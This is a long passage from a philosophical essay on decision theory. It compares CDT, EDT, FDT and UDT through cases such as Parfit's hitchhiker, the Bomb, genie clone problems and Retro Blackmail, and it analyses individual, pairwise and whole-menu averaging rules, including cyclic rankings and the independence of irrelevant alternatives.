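MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right, whereas he thinks FDT's defenders are mainly asking which decision procedure would serve an agent best. He prefers to judge acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects, a view he calls global CDT. On this view, defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still be better to be a person who cooperates, for example because others can often tell what sort of person they are dealing with.

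Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that theories such as FDT should not be called decision theories. On this reading, the agent makes one general commitment, as early as she can, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. She then does what FDT recommends, including taking Left, without having to claim that she can change the past or that taking Left is rational. Even a CDT agent can have reason to make this commitment, since a resolution can affect what she does later, just as resolving to get up early can get someone out of bed. Schmied regards it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of the bomb.

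Seeing the bomb is also strong evidence that she won't take Left. Suppose that before seeing the boxes she was 99.9999% sure she would. People who would take Left find a bomb once in a trillion trillion cases, and people who would take Right nearly always find one. Having seen the bomb, she should put the probability that she will take Left at about one in 10¹⁸. Although this prediction gives her no reason to take Right, it makes it very hard to imagine an agent who is truly committed to taking Left and is facing the bomb.

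Schmied offers the reading as a way for the two sides to talk, but ultimately rejects it. One reader proposed that the best algorithm to choose need not output the rational act, much as the best moral rules can forbid the best act. Schmied replied that supporters of FDT and UDT make the stranger claim that the seemingly irrational act is the correct one. Schmied added that they are right but need metaphysics to explain why. Wei Dai objected from the same side that it is too early to give up the word "rational", because a single account of rational action might still cover these cases.

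The commitment reading works well for an agent who is thinking ahead. She can agree with MacAskill about which acts are rational and still want to become someone who pays the driver. But the reading doesn't imply that an agent who made no commitment should take Left, and it also needs an account of which predictions and copies depend on the agent.

### When the choice affects whether the agent exists

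An agent can make a commitment only if he exists. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes a case devised by Schwarz in which an agent's existence depends on how people like him decide. A man is considering whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man might never have been born, and he would rather live miserably than not exist.

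Suppose the man values a childless life at 100, a miserable life with children at 60, and never existing at 0. Let p be the probability that his father followed FDT, and suppose his father would have had children if he did not follow it. By the man's prior, having children has an expected value of 60 and remaining childless has an expected value of (1 − p) × 100. Under FDT, he should have children if p is above 0.4, even though he already exists and nothing he does now can change that.

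The 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a similar case with a long delay. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and forecasts, with 99.9% accuracy, whether the agent would cut off her own leg thirty years after waking. It wakes her only if it forecasts that she would. If waking has value W and losing the leg reduces that value by L, the policy of cutting it off is worth 0.999 × (W − L), and the policy of keeping it is worth 0.001 × W. Cutting it off is the better policy whenever W exceeds L by more than about 0.1%. This case has the same structure as the hitchhiker case, so anyone who would pay the driver on policy grounds but keep the leg has to explain why the thirty-year delay matters.

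Updating on one's own existence can also lead to absurd choices. Suppose Omega wakes the agent in the year 2100 and hands her a button that lowers her utility by one unit if she presses it. She gets the button only if either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted she would press it, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted she wouldn't. Otherwise she wakes without a button. The two fates are equally likely, humanity's flourishing is worth 1,000,000 units, and Omega is right 99% of the time.

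If she updates on having the button separately for each choice, she gets

Press = 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 1 = 989,999

Do not press = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

So she presses, as though pressing could save humanity. By her prior, a policy of not pressing is worth 500,000 and a policy of pressing is worth half a unit less, because she holds the button half the time under either policy. Under UDT, she would therefore not press, which is surely right.

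She might try to avoid this by keeping her prior but giving no value to worlds where nobody hands her the button, since the person making this decision does not exist there. This halves both of the updated values, so she still presses. This approach also requires her to assign a value to worlds without her, and that value can change her decision.

Wei Dai suggested that an agent might care less about worlds in which she does not exist without ignoring them entirely. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the prize is $101 and the payment is $100. A fully updateless agent pays, because the policy is worth 50 cents in advance. An agent who gives the other world a weight w, where 1 is full concern, refuses if w is below about 0.99. With the original prize of $10,000, she pays as long as w is above 0.01. The compromise is attractive for small sums of money. In the button case, however, she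 presses unless w is above about 0.999999, because even a slight preference for worlds where she has the button outweighs its small cost.

Dai also suggested splitting the utility function, so that concern for others follows the prior while concern for oneself changes with what one observes. This handles the button better. Humanity's fate keeps its full weight and does not depend on her choice, so if her only selfish concern is the cost of pressing, she doesn't press. In Bomb, the split can favour Right, but oddly, the danger of burning hardly affects the calculation. Suppose she values her life at $1 billion in worlds where she sees the bomb and at w times as much elsewhere. A policy of taking Right makes it almost certain that she will see the bomb. If w is below 0.9999999, the extra value she places on her life in those worlds is worth the $100.

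### How early to fix the prior

To judge a policy in advance, the agent also needs a time or state of knowledge to judge it from. In Bomb, Left is better under a prior from before the forecast, but Right is better under the probabilities she has after reading the note.

The choice is harder when Omega replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose Omega picks a distant digit and asks for $100 if it is odd. An agent whose prior gives odd and even equal chances values paying at $4,950, as she would with a coin. If she already knows the digit when she forms her prior, and it is odd, paying is worth −$100. Refusing seems sensible if Omega uses the first digit, which everyone knows is 3. It is less clear what she should do if she could work out the digit in a minute.

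A very early prior can also include possibilities that no living person has taken seriously. Suppose Omega says it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone alive has always seen a blue sky, so nobody ever had a selfish reason to commit to paying. An agent following a prior fixed at any point in her adult life would refuse to pay, but she could end up paying if her prior left out the colour of the sky.

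An earlier prior lets a policy take account of more predictors, but it may be a worse guide to the world. As a child, the agent may have held beliefs that she now rejects, and she has little reason to be bound by them. She also can't always use the prior she had at a real moment in her life, because she would need a moment when she knew Omega's rules but not the result, and there may never have been one for her or anyone else.

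On the commitment reading, the natural date is the day she made the commitment. Two agents with the same evidence might then rightly act differently because one took up decision theory a year earlier. Or perhaps no single mugging has a right answer, and a theory could instead judge an agent's long-run habits, since an agent who refuses a few early muggings and pays in the rest loses only a limited amount while learning. That may suit a learning program, but it doesn't help someone who will face only one such choice.

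### Scoring a theory by imposing it on a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explicitly takes the standpoint of a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow a decision theory d, perhaps through education. The theory's score is E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if they all followed it. This gives a common standard for comparing CDT and EDT, instead of using each theory's own formula for evaluating acts.

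Sjölander simplifies the comparison by assuming that people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and that the theory affects their utility only through their acts. Under these assumptions, he proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT, and that no theory scores higher than what he calls personal decision theory, in which each person maximizes their own utility instead of the population average. If smoking benefits most people but harms a few, everyone should smoke according to CDT, but those few should not according to personal decision theory.

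The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory someone follows. Let x be the sure prize and z the large one. The score is then

E(U(d)) = x × P(two boxes under d) + z × (1 − P(forecast of two boxes under d))

CDT has everyone take both boxes, and EDT has everyone take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two boxes. CDT scores higher exactly when

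Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. If the forecast follows the imposed theory perfectly, Δ is 1 and EDT scores $999,000 more. If the predictor looks only at age and education, Δ is 0 and CDT scores $1,000 more. The predictor's past accuracy does not determine which theory scores more. Neal's predictor, who sorts people into groups, can be right 77% of the time and still make the same forecasts after everyone's theory has changed.

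Sjölander does not score FDT, but his formula can be applied to it. He assumes that the forecast depends only on which act a theory recommends, so any theory that tells everyone to take one box scores the same as EDT. FDT's advice depends on how the forecast is made, so FDT would match the better score both when Δ is 1 and when Δ is 0, provided the agents have the right graph.

A theory that randomizes between the two choices can sometimes do better. Let p be the probability of two-boxing that the theory prescribes, and let q(p) be the probability that the predictor then forecasts two-boxing. If q(p) rises slowly at first, as with q(p) = p², the best p is x/(2z), or 0.0005. The average payoff is then $1,000,000.25, which is 25 cents more than always taking one box yields.

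Left scores higher on the same measure in Bomb if the policy-maker trains people before the predictor makes its forecasts. People trained to take Left would almost never find a bomb, while people trained to take Right would nearly always pay $100. If the training comes after the predictor has filled the boxes, it cannot change the forecasts, and Right scores higher. MacAskill's agent already has the note in her hand, so she is in the second situation. A defender of Left still has to explain why she should be judged as if the policy were chosen before the prediction.

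## When the choice changes who could be the agent

The agent in the Bomb case knows who she is and what each box will do to her. An agent with copies may not know which of several people she is, because they all see and remember the same things. Her reference class then includes all of them. In some cases this class is decision-dependent, which means that its membership changes with the option she chooses. Suppose a genie creates clones of her only if it predicts that she will make the greedier of two wishes. If she makes that wish, she might be a clone, but if she makes the other, she must be the original.

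Participants in forum discussions of UDT took up this problem in 2018. It affects any method that averages over the people an agent might be, because the list of people to average over now depends on the option chosen. The problem may also be less unusual than the genie example suggests. Almost any act has small effects that spread and eventually change who exists. If people in the distant future simulate someone in the agent's exact position, almost any act could change how many such simulations they run. That argument makes the strong assumption that the simulations are so detailed that the people inside them can't tell they are simulated. In the cases below, the setup itself makes the list depend on the choice.

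### Four cases

The first case is a version of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues the agent from the desert only if he expects her to pay him in town. Yudkowsky and Soares make the rescue worth $1,000,000 and the payment $1,000, and their driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. In the version used here, the driver always recognises people who will pay, but he also picks up 1% of hitchhikers regardless of whether they would pay.

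Suppose 100 hitchhikers all decide alike. If they would pay the driver after reaching town, all 100 get there. If they would refuse, one gets there and 99 die. Those who reach town choose whether to pay, and learn a week later whether the driver would have taken them regardless. Someone who has just paid thinks there is a 99% chance that refusing would have left her in the desert, so she is glad she paid. Someone who has just refused can infer that the driver would have taken her anyway, so she is glad she kept her money. Each choice looks right just after it is made, although one payer in 100 will regret paying when the week is up.

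Gratitude makes it hard to judge this case on self-interest alone. In a harsher version, the driver rescues the agent's whole family and then demands the death of half of them, chosen at random. Few people would feel they owed him that. An agent with no qualms about cheating him still has to work out whether planning to do so would benefit her.

In the Evil Genie problem, a genie offers the agent a choice between a million dollars and being pelted with rotten eggs. If it predicts that she will take the money, it also creates many clones of her, who face what looks like the same offer and cannot tell that they are clones. The clones choose as she does, and the genie tortures them but gives the original the million. The agent regrets her choice either way. If she has just asked for the money, she is almost certainly a clone and should expect torture. If she has just asked for the eggs, she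 knows that there are no clones, so she is the original and could have had the million.

The Dilution Genie, a kinder variant, offers an agent $1,000,001 or $10. If it predicts that she will take the larger sum, it creates 999,999 clones who face the same apparent choice but each get only $1. As before, an agent who takes the $10 knows that she is the original and has passed up a million dollars. An agent who chooses the larger sum will almost certainly get $1. But if the decision had gone the other way, she would almost certainly never have existed, so she has no reason for regret unless she would rather not have lived.

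Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail extends their story about the researcher who releases a virus that would cost a wealthy AI system $150 million, but only if he expects the system to pay $100 million to disable it. In this version, the virus would cost him $150 million as well. He predicts the system's response from its original source code, and the system can rewrite itself after he obtains the code but before he decides whether to release the virus.

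A CDT agent would not use this chance to make itself refuse, because it treats the program the researcher studies as separate from itself. If that program would rewrite itself, the researcher will stay away whatever the agent does now. If it would not, the virus will come, and an agent that has committed to refusing will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the modification.

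Suppose this researcher always forecasts the agent's choice correctly. If the agent would pay, he releases the virus, and one agent faces the demand and has reason to regret being disposed to pay. If the agent would refuse, he never releases the virus and nobody faces the demand. This assumes that he can forecast the choice without creating a conscious copy of the agent, which might face a simulated demand.

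The table quantifies these reactions. The Evil Genie figures are based on the assumptions that there are 999 clones, that torture is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that a pelting is as bad as losing $100. The last column shows what the same people would have averaged under the other option, counting death and never existing as zero. The agent regrets her choice when that figure is higher than their average under the option she chose.

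| Option | Who faces the decision | Their average | Same people, other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker: pay | All 100 | $999,000 | $10,000 |
| Hitchhiker: refuse | 1 of 100 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
| Evil Genie: money | Original and 999 clones | −$998,000 | −$0.10 |
| Evil Genie: eggs | Original | −$100 | $1,000,000 |
| Dilution Genie: $1,000,001 | Original and 999,999 clones | $2 | $0.00001 |
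| Dilution Genie: $10 | Original | $10 | $1,000,001 |
| Retro Blackmail: pay | One agent | −$100 million | $0 |
| Retro Blackmail: refuse | Nobody | None | None |

Regret is a poor guide to these decisions because the hitchhiker would endorse either choice and the Evil Genie's victim would endorse neither.

### Individual averages

The simplest averaging rule scores an option by the mean outcome of the people who face the decision if the agent chooses that option. This is the rule of individual averages:

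I(a) = (1 / n(a)) × Σ uᵢ(a)

Here n(a) is the number of people who face the decision if the agent chooses a, and uᵢ(a) is the outcome for person i. The sum covers only those n(a) people. The rule assumes that everyone who faces the decision makes the same choice, as copies do. Two other rules, discussed later, also count people who would face the decision under another option.

For the hitchhiker, the scores are

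I(pay) = (100 × 999,000) / 100 = $999,000

I(refuse) = (1 × 1,000,000) / 1 = $1,000,000

Under this rule, she refuses. The 99 people who die in the desert don't lower the score for refusing, because they never reach town to face the decision. If the average covered all 100 hitchhikers under both options, paying would be worth $999,000 and refusing $10,000.

The driver's error rate doesn't appear in either score. If he picked up only one refuser in 10,000, refusing would still score $1,000,000, because the average includes only refusers who survive. If he made fewer mistakes, more refusers would die, but the average would still leave them out. EDT gives the same advice in town, for much the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an EDT agent takes her safe arrival as given, so learning that she was about to lose $1,000 would be bad news.

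The same rule gives the opposite advice a few hours earlier. Suppose the hitchhikers can bind themselves to pay while they are still in the desert. All 100 face this decision whatever they choose, so binding themselves scores $999,000, and staying free to refuse scores $10,000. An agent who follows the rule would give up almost $989,000 of the value of her rescue to be bound, and on reaching town she would wish she were free. Her values stay the same, but the rule has her average over a different group of people once she is in town.

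In the Dilution Genie case, taking the larger sum scores

(1,000,001 + 999,999 × 1) / 1,000,000 = $2

Taking the $10 scores $10, so the rule recommends it, even though it is the one option the agent would regret. This result is stranger than the hitchhiker's because hardly anyone benefits. The original gives up $999,991, and the clones, who would each have had a dollar, are never created. The larger sum scores lower only because taking it creates many people with small winnings, who pull the average down.

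The rule scores the eggs at −$100 and the Evil Genie's money at −$998,000, so it recommends the eggs, and most people would probably agree. But that result depends on how terrible the torture is. A similar case without clones or predictions shows how the rule can go wrong when the harm is the same under both options.

Ten selfish people who reason alike go to sleep. An experimenter wakes one of them at random and offers her two buttons. The first gives her a mild electric shock and ends the experiment. The second gives her a candy bar, and the experimenter then wakes the other nine in separate rooms and makes each what seems to be the same offer. For these nine, the first button does nothing and the second gives a shock. All ten know the rules, but nobody who wakes can tell whether she was woken first. Let a shock be worth −1 and a candy bar 1.

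If they are disposed to press the first button, only one person faces the decision, and the average is −1. If they are disposed to press the second, all ten face it. One gets a candy bar and nine get shocks, so the average is −0.8. The rule therefore recommends the second button, which leads to nine shocks instead of one. Before going to sleep, each of the ten would have wanted everyone to press the first, because her expected outcome would be −0.1 instead of −0.8. The first button scores worse only because its average leaves out the nine people who sleep through the experiment unharmed.

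### Why count only those who face the choice

These results are uncomfortable, but there is a serious argument for the rule. The agent averages because she doesn't know who she is, so the average should cover only the people she might be. A hitchhiker who can see that she is in town knows she is not one of the people in the desert. If she is selfish, it is hard to see why their outcomes should affect what she does now.

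If she refuses, the 99 hitchhikers who died are counterfactual bystanders, people who would have been in her position only under an option that nobody took. The rule of individual averages always excludes such people, as a selfish agent might expect of a rule meant to represent her uncertainty about herself.

Sometimes the list of people the agent could be clearly should also change with the option. Suppose an agent can take $100, take $50, or have many clones of herself created who each lose $1,000. The clones' losses count against the third option, since she would probably be one of them. They are no reason to prefer $50 to $100, because neither of those options creates clones. An average that covers the people she could be under each option gets this case right without a special rule.

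The reply that an agent should care about her copies as she cares about herself, wherever they end up, is much weaker for semi-clones. Semi-clones choose as she does in the situation at issue but otherwise have different lives. A semi-clone might come from another country, have a different personality and different tastes, and even have helped to murder the agent's family. The driver's forecast treats the two alike because their decisions match, but a selfish agent has no obvious reason to want this person to survive the desert. She has to take a semi-clone's outcome into account only while she can't rule out being that semi-clone.

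A refuser can admit that she would have died if the driver had not made one of his mistakes, and reply that he did make one. She can add that there might instead have been a driver who rescued only those who would refuse to pay. Nobody thinks she should plan for him, so she sees no reason to count one unrealised possibility and not the other. This part of the argument is less convincing, because the two possibilities had very different probabilities before she was picked up. She knows that her driver nearly always leaves refusers behind, but she has no evidence that the other driver exists. She can accept this difference without deciding whether either possibility should matter to her after the rescue.

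The difficulty is in comparing the two averages. Each is what the agent should expect once she has settled on an option. If she will refuse, she is the person with the free ride and will have $1,000,000. If she will pay, she could be any of the 100 and will have $999,000. But the difference between the averages doesn't measure what paying does to anybody in particular. One hitchhiker reaches town under both options, and paying costs her $1,000. Each of the other 99 gains $999,000 from being disposed to pay, but the comparison omits this gain because the average for refusing doesn't include them.

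Someone who accepts EDT may not mind this, since EDT also evaluates each act only by what the agent should expect given that act. Anyone who thinks a decision should depend on the difference the choice makes will want the acts compared over the same people, which individual averages do not guarantee.

### When nobody faces the decision

Some options have no average to compare. If the driver never makes a mistake, no refuser reaches town, so n(refuse) is zero and the formula divides by zero. The same thing happens in Retro Blackmail if the researcher never makes a mistake. Refusing still has consequences, since the hitchhiker dies in the first case and the AI system keeps its money in the second. The rule can't take account of either result because nobody experiences it while facing the decision.

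One possible fix is to score an empty class as zero, but whether this helps depends on where zero falls on the utility scale. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* gives the hitchhiker −1,000,000 for being left in the desert and −50 for paying. On that scale, paying scores −50 and refusing scores zero, so she would refuse and die. If surviving is instead worth 1,000,000 and dying is worth zero, paying scores 999,950, so she pays. Expected utility theory treats the two scales as describing the same preferences, so the choice of scale should not determine whether she lives.

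Retro Blackmail has the same problem. If the scale measures losses, paying scores −$100 million and the empty option scores zero, so the agent refuses. But if the agent has $1 billion and the scale measures total wealth, paying scores $900 million and the empty option still scores zero. The agent then pays the blackmailer, although refusing would have left it with the full $1 billion.

Another repair is to delete any option that leaves nobody in the agent's position. EDT has a precedent for this: Yudkowsky and Soares add to its formula that the agent doesn't consider acts with probability zero. Deletion helps the hitchhiker, because without the option of refusing, she pays and the driver rescues her. But it also removes refusing in Retro Blackmail, so the agent pays $100 million to a researcher who would have left it alone if it had been disposed to refuse.

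In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz holds that someone who is actually facing blackmail should pay. Even if he is right, deletion is a bad rule, because it removes refusal whatever the price. Suppose the researcher demands $500 million to prevent $150 million of damage, and still releases the virus only if he foresees payment. Again, nobody who refuses would face the demand, so the rule deletes refusal and the agent pays $500 million. Schwarz's reason for paying, that it is cheaper than the damage, no longer applies. An EDT agent that was certain the researcher never errs would have the same problem, because it would give refusing a probability of zero once the demand arrived.

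A third repair is to pretend that every predictor has some small chance of error. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* describes a driver who draws a number from 1 to 10,000, picks everyone up if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. It is then easy to imagine a refuser in town, even if the number drawn was 120. The objection is that an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one.

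This repair gives individual averages worse results than the objection suggests. With any error at all, refusing scores $1,000,000 for the hitchhiker, so she refuses to pay the driver whose help she needs. If the researcher releases the virus regardless in 1% of cases, paying scores −$100 million and refusing scores −$150 million, so the agent pays him. Yet a disposition to refuse would have deterred him in the other 99% of cases, and would have cost the agent an average of only $1.5 million over all cases.

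Soares and Fallenstein describe a related fault in EDT agents that assign a small probability to acts they will not take. Suppose an agent would take the best action only if cosmic rays had scrambled its circuits. Given that it takes this action, it is probably damaged and needs an expensive reset, so the best action looks bad. In both examples, the agent can assign the option a value only by imagining that something has gone wrong, so the value mostly reflects what went wrong.

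*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* proposes another way to make sense of the missing refuser, by distinguishing being in a situation from receiving an input. It is contradictory to suppose that someone who never pays has reached town with a perfect driver. But her decision procedure can still take the observations "first the desert, then town" as an input, and it will return "don't pay". The driver can base his forecast on that output even though she will never make those observations. UDT already allows for this, since a policy also specifies outputs for inputs that nobody following it could receive.

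This explains how a perfect driver can forecast what a refuser would do in town. But the rule still has no one to average over, because an output is not a person with a payoff. To score refusing, the agent has to count someone who would be in town only if she paid, and individual averages exclude such people.

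## Averages taken over pairs of options or over the whole menu

Two averaging rules from the 2018 forum discussions also count people who would face the decision only if the agent took a different option.

Under pairwise averages, the agent compares two options at a time. She lists everyone who would face the decision under either option, and averages over that same list for both. Write N(a) for the set of people who face the decision if she chooses a. The score of a when compared with b is

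P(a; b) = (1 / |N(a) ∪ N(b)|) × Σ uᵢ(a)

The sum covers everyone in N(a) or N(b), a total of |N(a) ∪ N(b)| people. A person adds zero to the sum if they would not exist if she chose a.

Under overall averages, she makes a single list for the whole menu:

O(a) = (1 / |N|) × Σ uᵢ(a)

Here N contains everyone who would face the decision under at least one available option, including options she would never choose. Non-existence again counts as zero. The rules give identical scores on a menu of two options, but they can differ when there are three or more.

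### The earlier cases rescored

The earlier cases all have two options, so one table covers both rules. The last row is the experiment in which ten sleepers choose between buttons that deliver shocks and a candy bar.

| Case | Scores | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Pay $999,000, refuse $10,000 | Pay |
| Hitchhiker, perfect driver | Pay $999,000, refuse $0 | Pay |
| Evil Genie | Money −$998,000, eggs −$0.10 | Eggs |
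| Dilution Genie | $1,000,001 scores $2, $10 scores $0.00001 | $1,000,001 |
| Retro Blackmail | Pay −$100 million, refuse $0 | Refuse |
| Ten sleepers | First button −0.1, second button −0.8 | First button |

Individual averages went wrong or gave no answer in every case here except the Evil Genie. These results are better because both options are averaged over the same people, so the difference between their scores is the average difference the choice makes to those people. The 99 hitchhikers who die in the desert lower the score for refusing. The driver's accuracy also matters. If he picks up a fraction e of refusers, refusing scores e × $1,000,000, and paying is better unless e is above 0.999. The hitchhiker also gets the same advice in the desert and in town, so she has no reason to give up part of the value of her rescue to bind herself in advance.

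The hitchhiker's survival also no longer depends on where the scale's zero is set, because adding a million to every outcome raises both scores by a million and doesn't change which is higher.

Zero still matters when an option creates people. In the two genie cases, anyone who doesn't face the decision doesn't exist, so the agent compares two totals divided by the same number. Suppose a genie offers her a choice between $1,000,000 for herself and $1 each for herself and two million new clones. Creating the clones scores $1 and taking the million scores about 50 cents, so under both rules she should give up $999,999 to bring two million people into existence with a dollar each. Under individual averages, she should take the million. A selfish agent will probably think that individual averages get this case right, and she may also wonder why she should count hitchhikers in the desert when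 she can see that she is in town.

The Evil Genie's victim is no better off than before, since she still chooses the eggs and regrets it.

### Rankings that go in a circle

The Staircase Prediction Problem shows how a third option can affect pairwise averages. Seven identical clones can each wake in town or on a plain, and none knows which clone she is. A perfect predictor forecasts which of three options, A, B or C, person 1 would choose if she woke in town, and this forecast determines who wakes in town. Every clone who wakes there chooses as person 1 would. The clones on the plain make no choice, but they receive whatever that option gives them.

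Each comparison between two options covers six of the seven people. B beats A by 2/6 to 1/6, C beats B by 1/6 to 0/6, and A beats C by 1/6 to 0/6. The agent's ranking is therefore cyclic, with no option at the top.

B scores 2/6 against A but 0 against C, although its consequences are the same in both comparisons. If no payoff is negative, this can happen only if one person receives everything B provides and is left out of the comparison with C.

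Four people are enough to produce a circle and show how it arises:

| Option | Who faces the decision | Who receives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Persons 1 and 2 | Person 4 |
| B | Persons 1 and 3 | Person 2 |
| C | Persons 1 and 4 | Person 3 |

Everyone else receives 0. To compare A with B, the agent counts persons 1, 2 and 3. Person 2 receives 1 under B, and none of the three receives anything under A, so B wins by 1/3 to 0. The other two comparisons work the same way:

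| Comparison | People counted | Result | Person left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2, 3 | B wins, 1/3 to 0 | Person 4, who receives 1 under A |
| B and C | 1, 3, 4 | C wins, 1/3 to 0 | Person 2, who receives 1 under B |
| C and A | 1, 2, 4 | A wins, 1/3 to 0 | Person 3, who receives 1 under C |

Each row leaves out the person who benefits from the losing option. Including that person would tie the two options at 1/4 each. The three options are equally good for the group, since each gives 1 to one person and nothing to the other three.

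Going from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A leaves everyone where they started. Person 4 loses 1 in the first step and gets it back in the last. The comparison of A with B omits her loss, because she faces the decision under neither option, but the comparison of C with A includes her gain. The same is true of persons 2 and 3, so pairwise averages count three gains and none of the three matching losses.

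Leaving someone out does no harm if she fares equally well under both options. In the earlier choice between $100, $50 and creating clones who lose money, the clones don't exist under either of the first two options, so $100 beats $50 whether or not the agent counts them. Preferences can form a circle only if the choice between two options affects someone who wouldn't face the decision under either one.

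### The Catastrophe Button

Overall averages cannot rank options in a circle, because each option has one score on a given menu and numbers can always be ordered. In the four-person case, all three options score 1/4. But an option's score depends on what else is on the menu. If C were unavailable, person 4 would drop off the list and B would beat A by 1/3 to 0.

The Catastrophe Button shows how this can lead an agent to choose the worse option. There are three people and three options, and again a forecast of person 1's choice determines who wakes in town. Option C is to press a button that causes an unimaginably bad outcome, so nobody wants to press it. Person 3 wakes in town only if the forecast is C. Without person 3, the average is 3 for A and 4 for B, so B is better. But overall averages include person 3 because C is available, so the scores become 2 for A and about −333 for B, and the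 agent chooses A.

These averages fit the following payoffs:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average of 1 and 2 | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | −1,007 | 4 | −333 |

Person 3 is a counterfactual bystander, since she would be in the agent's position only if the agent pressed the button, but B is still terrible for her. Someone who cares about her therefore has a good reason to choose A, and the reason is equally good with or without the button. Someone who cares only about the people she might be has a reason to choose B, even when there is a button, because she knows she won't press it. It is hard to find an attitude towards person 3 that would make sense of switching from B to A when someone installs the button.

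The 99 hitchhikers who die if they refuse to pay are also counterfactual bystanders, and the new rules did better in that case because they included them. These hitchhikers would be in town if the agent paid, and paying is one of the two options she is comparing. Person 3, however, enters the comparison of A with B only because of a third option. Pairwise averages include the hitchhikers but leave Person 3 out of that comparison, so they favour B over A with or without the button. They also rank both options above pressing it.

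The same objection to overall averages appeared in an earlier exchange about the Evil Genie, which added an option called Z. If the predictor expects the agent to choose Z, it temporarily overwrites everyone else's minds, so that they all seem to be in her situation. Z is also so bad that nobody should choose it.

In a numerical version, 100 people are in separate rooms, and only the choice of the person in room 1 affects what anyone receives. Only room 1 is red if the forecast is A or B, but all the rooms are red if it is Z. The agent sees that her room is red.

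| Option | Person in room 1 | Each of the other 99 | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −10 | −8.9 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Z | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

If A and B are the only options, the agent knows from the red walls that she is in room 1, and she chooses A, which gives 100 instead of 50. Once Z is also available, overall averages cover all 100 people, and she chooses B.

One participant replied that she should choose B whether or not Z is available, because she should care about all her copies. The participant said it would obviously be right for one copy to pay ten dollars so that another received a million, but allowed that an agent who cares nothing for people with altered minds should choose A. The two sides disagreed about whom she should care about, but on both views the availability of Z should not change her choice.

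Pairwise averages give the same answer with and without Z, but only because Z is so bad. Consider a milder version of the case that causes trouble for overall averages, in which Z gives everyone −5 instead of −1,000. A still beats B by 100 to 50, since only the person in room 1 faces the decision under either option. Comparisons with Z cover all 100 people, so B beats Z by 0.5 to −5, and Z beats A by −5 to −8.9. Pairwise averages therefore produce a cycle, with A ranked over B, B over Z, and Z over A.

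The pairwise and whole-menu rules agree whenever only two options are available. Suppose pairwise averages rank three options in a circle. Averages over the whole menu always produce an order, so when all three options are available, they must reverse at least one of the pairwise rankings or turn it into a tie. If an agent switches from the pairwise rule to the whole-menu rule to escape a circle, a third option will therefore affect how she ranks some pair.

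### Why a circle is a problem

A cyclic ranking gives the agent no best option to choose, because each of the three options loses to another. She could compare two options, discard the loser and compare the winner with the third, but the result depends on which pair she compares first. In the four-person case, the option she leaves out of the first comparison always wins.

The order of the comparisons can matter a great deal. In the milder version of option Z, suppose she compares A with B first. A beats B, Z then beats A, and she chooses Z. Each step follows the rule, but all 100 people lose 5. Under B, which she had already discarded, one person would have gained 50 and nobody would have lost anything.

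Philosophers also object that an agent with a cyclic ranking can be exploited. Suppose she plans to choose A, and someone offers to let her switch to B for a small fee, then to C for another, and then back to A for a third. If each fee is smaller than the apparent gain, she accepts all three and ends up with her original plan and less money. She can avoid this by looking ahead and refusing one of the trades, but then she is no longer acting on her pairwise ranking. The exploitation is harder to arrange with a predictor, who has to make the forecast before anyone wakes. A second offer might also tell the agent something about who she is. The objection from an option that is worse for everybody doesn't depend on a series of trades.

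Some philosophers think avoiding circles is important enough to overrule strong intuitions. In *Push the Button* (2012), Arif Ahmed defends CDT against cases in which the act CDT recommends will probably cause the best outcome, but choosing that act is evidence that it will cause the worst. Many philosophers have concluded from such cases that CDT needs changing or replacing. Ahmed argues that anyone who trusts intuition there must violate transitivity in another case (if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A). He considers that violation untenable, so he concludes that CDT stands. By this standard pairwise averages fail, because their main attraction is fitting intuitions about hitchhikers and blackmailers.

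A defender of pairwise averages could deny that "beats" means "is better than". On this view, "B beats A" means only that the agent should choose B when A and B are the only options. The circle is then not a contradiction, because each comparison is about a different group of people. But the defender now needs a separate rule for menus of three or more options, and the obvious candidates are poor. If the rule permits every option in a circle, the agent may choose the milder Z, which is worse than B for everyone. If it permits none, she acts wrongly whatever she chooses, even when the options are as evenly matched as in the four-person case.

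### Why an unused option should not decide

The objection to overall averages appeals to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option to a menu should not change how the existing options compare with one another. For example, someone who prefers fish to chicken shouldn't switch to chicken on hearing that the kitchen also has beef.

The principle has apparent exceptions. A dish that nobody orders may show that the chef is highly skilled, which is a reason to try something ambitious. A polite guest may take the middle-sized slice of cake when there is a larger one, but not when it would be the largest left. In the first example the extra option carries information, and in the second it changes whether the guest is taking the largest slice. The Catastrophe Button does neither, because the agent already knows what A and B would do to each person, and they do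 exactly the same when there is no button.

Meacham, whose theory of comprehensive strategies came up earlier, is less committed to the principle. In a discussion of population ethics, Meacham argues that violating it does not by itself count against a theory, because ordinary moral judgments seem to violate it too. Meacham therefore thinks that accepting the principle requires an argument, although it holds on some plausible views, such as pure consequentialism.

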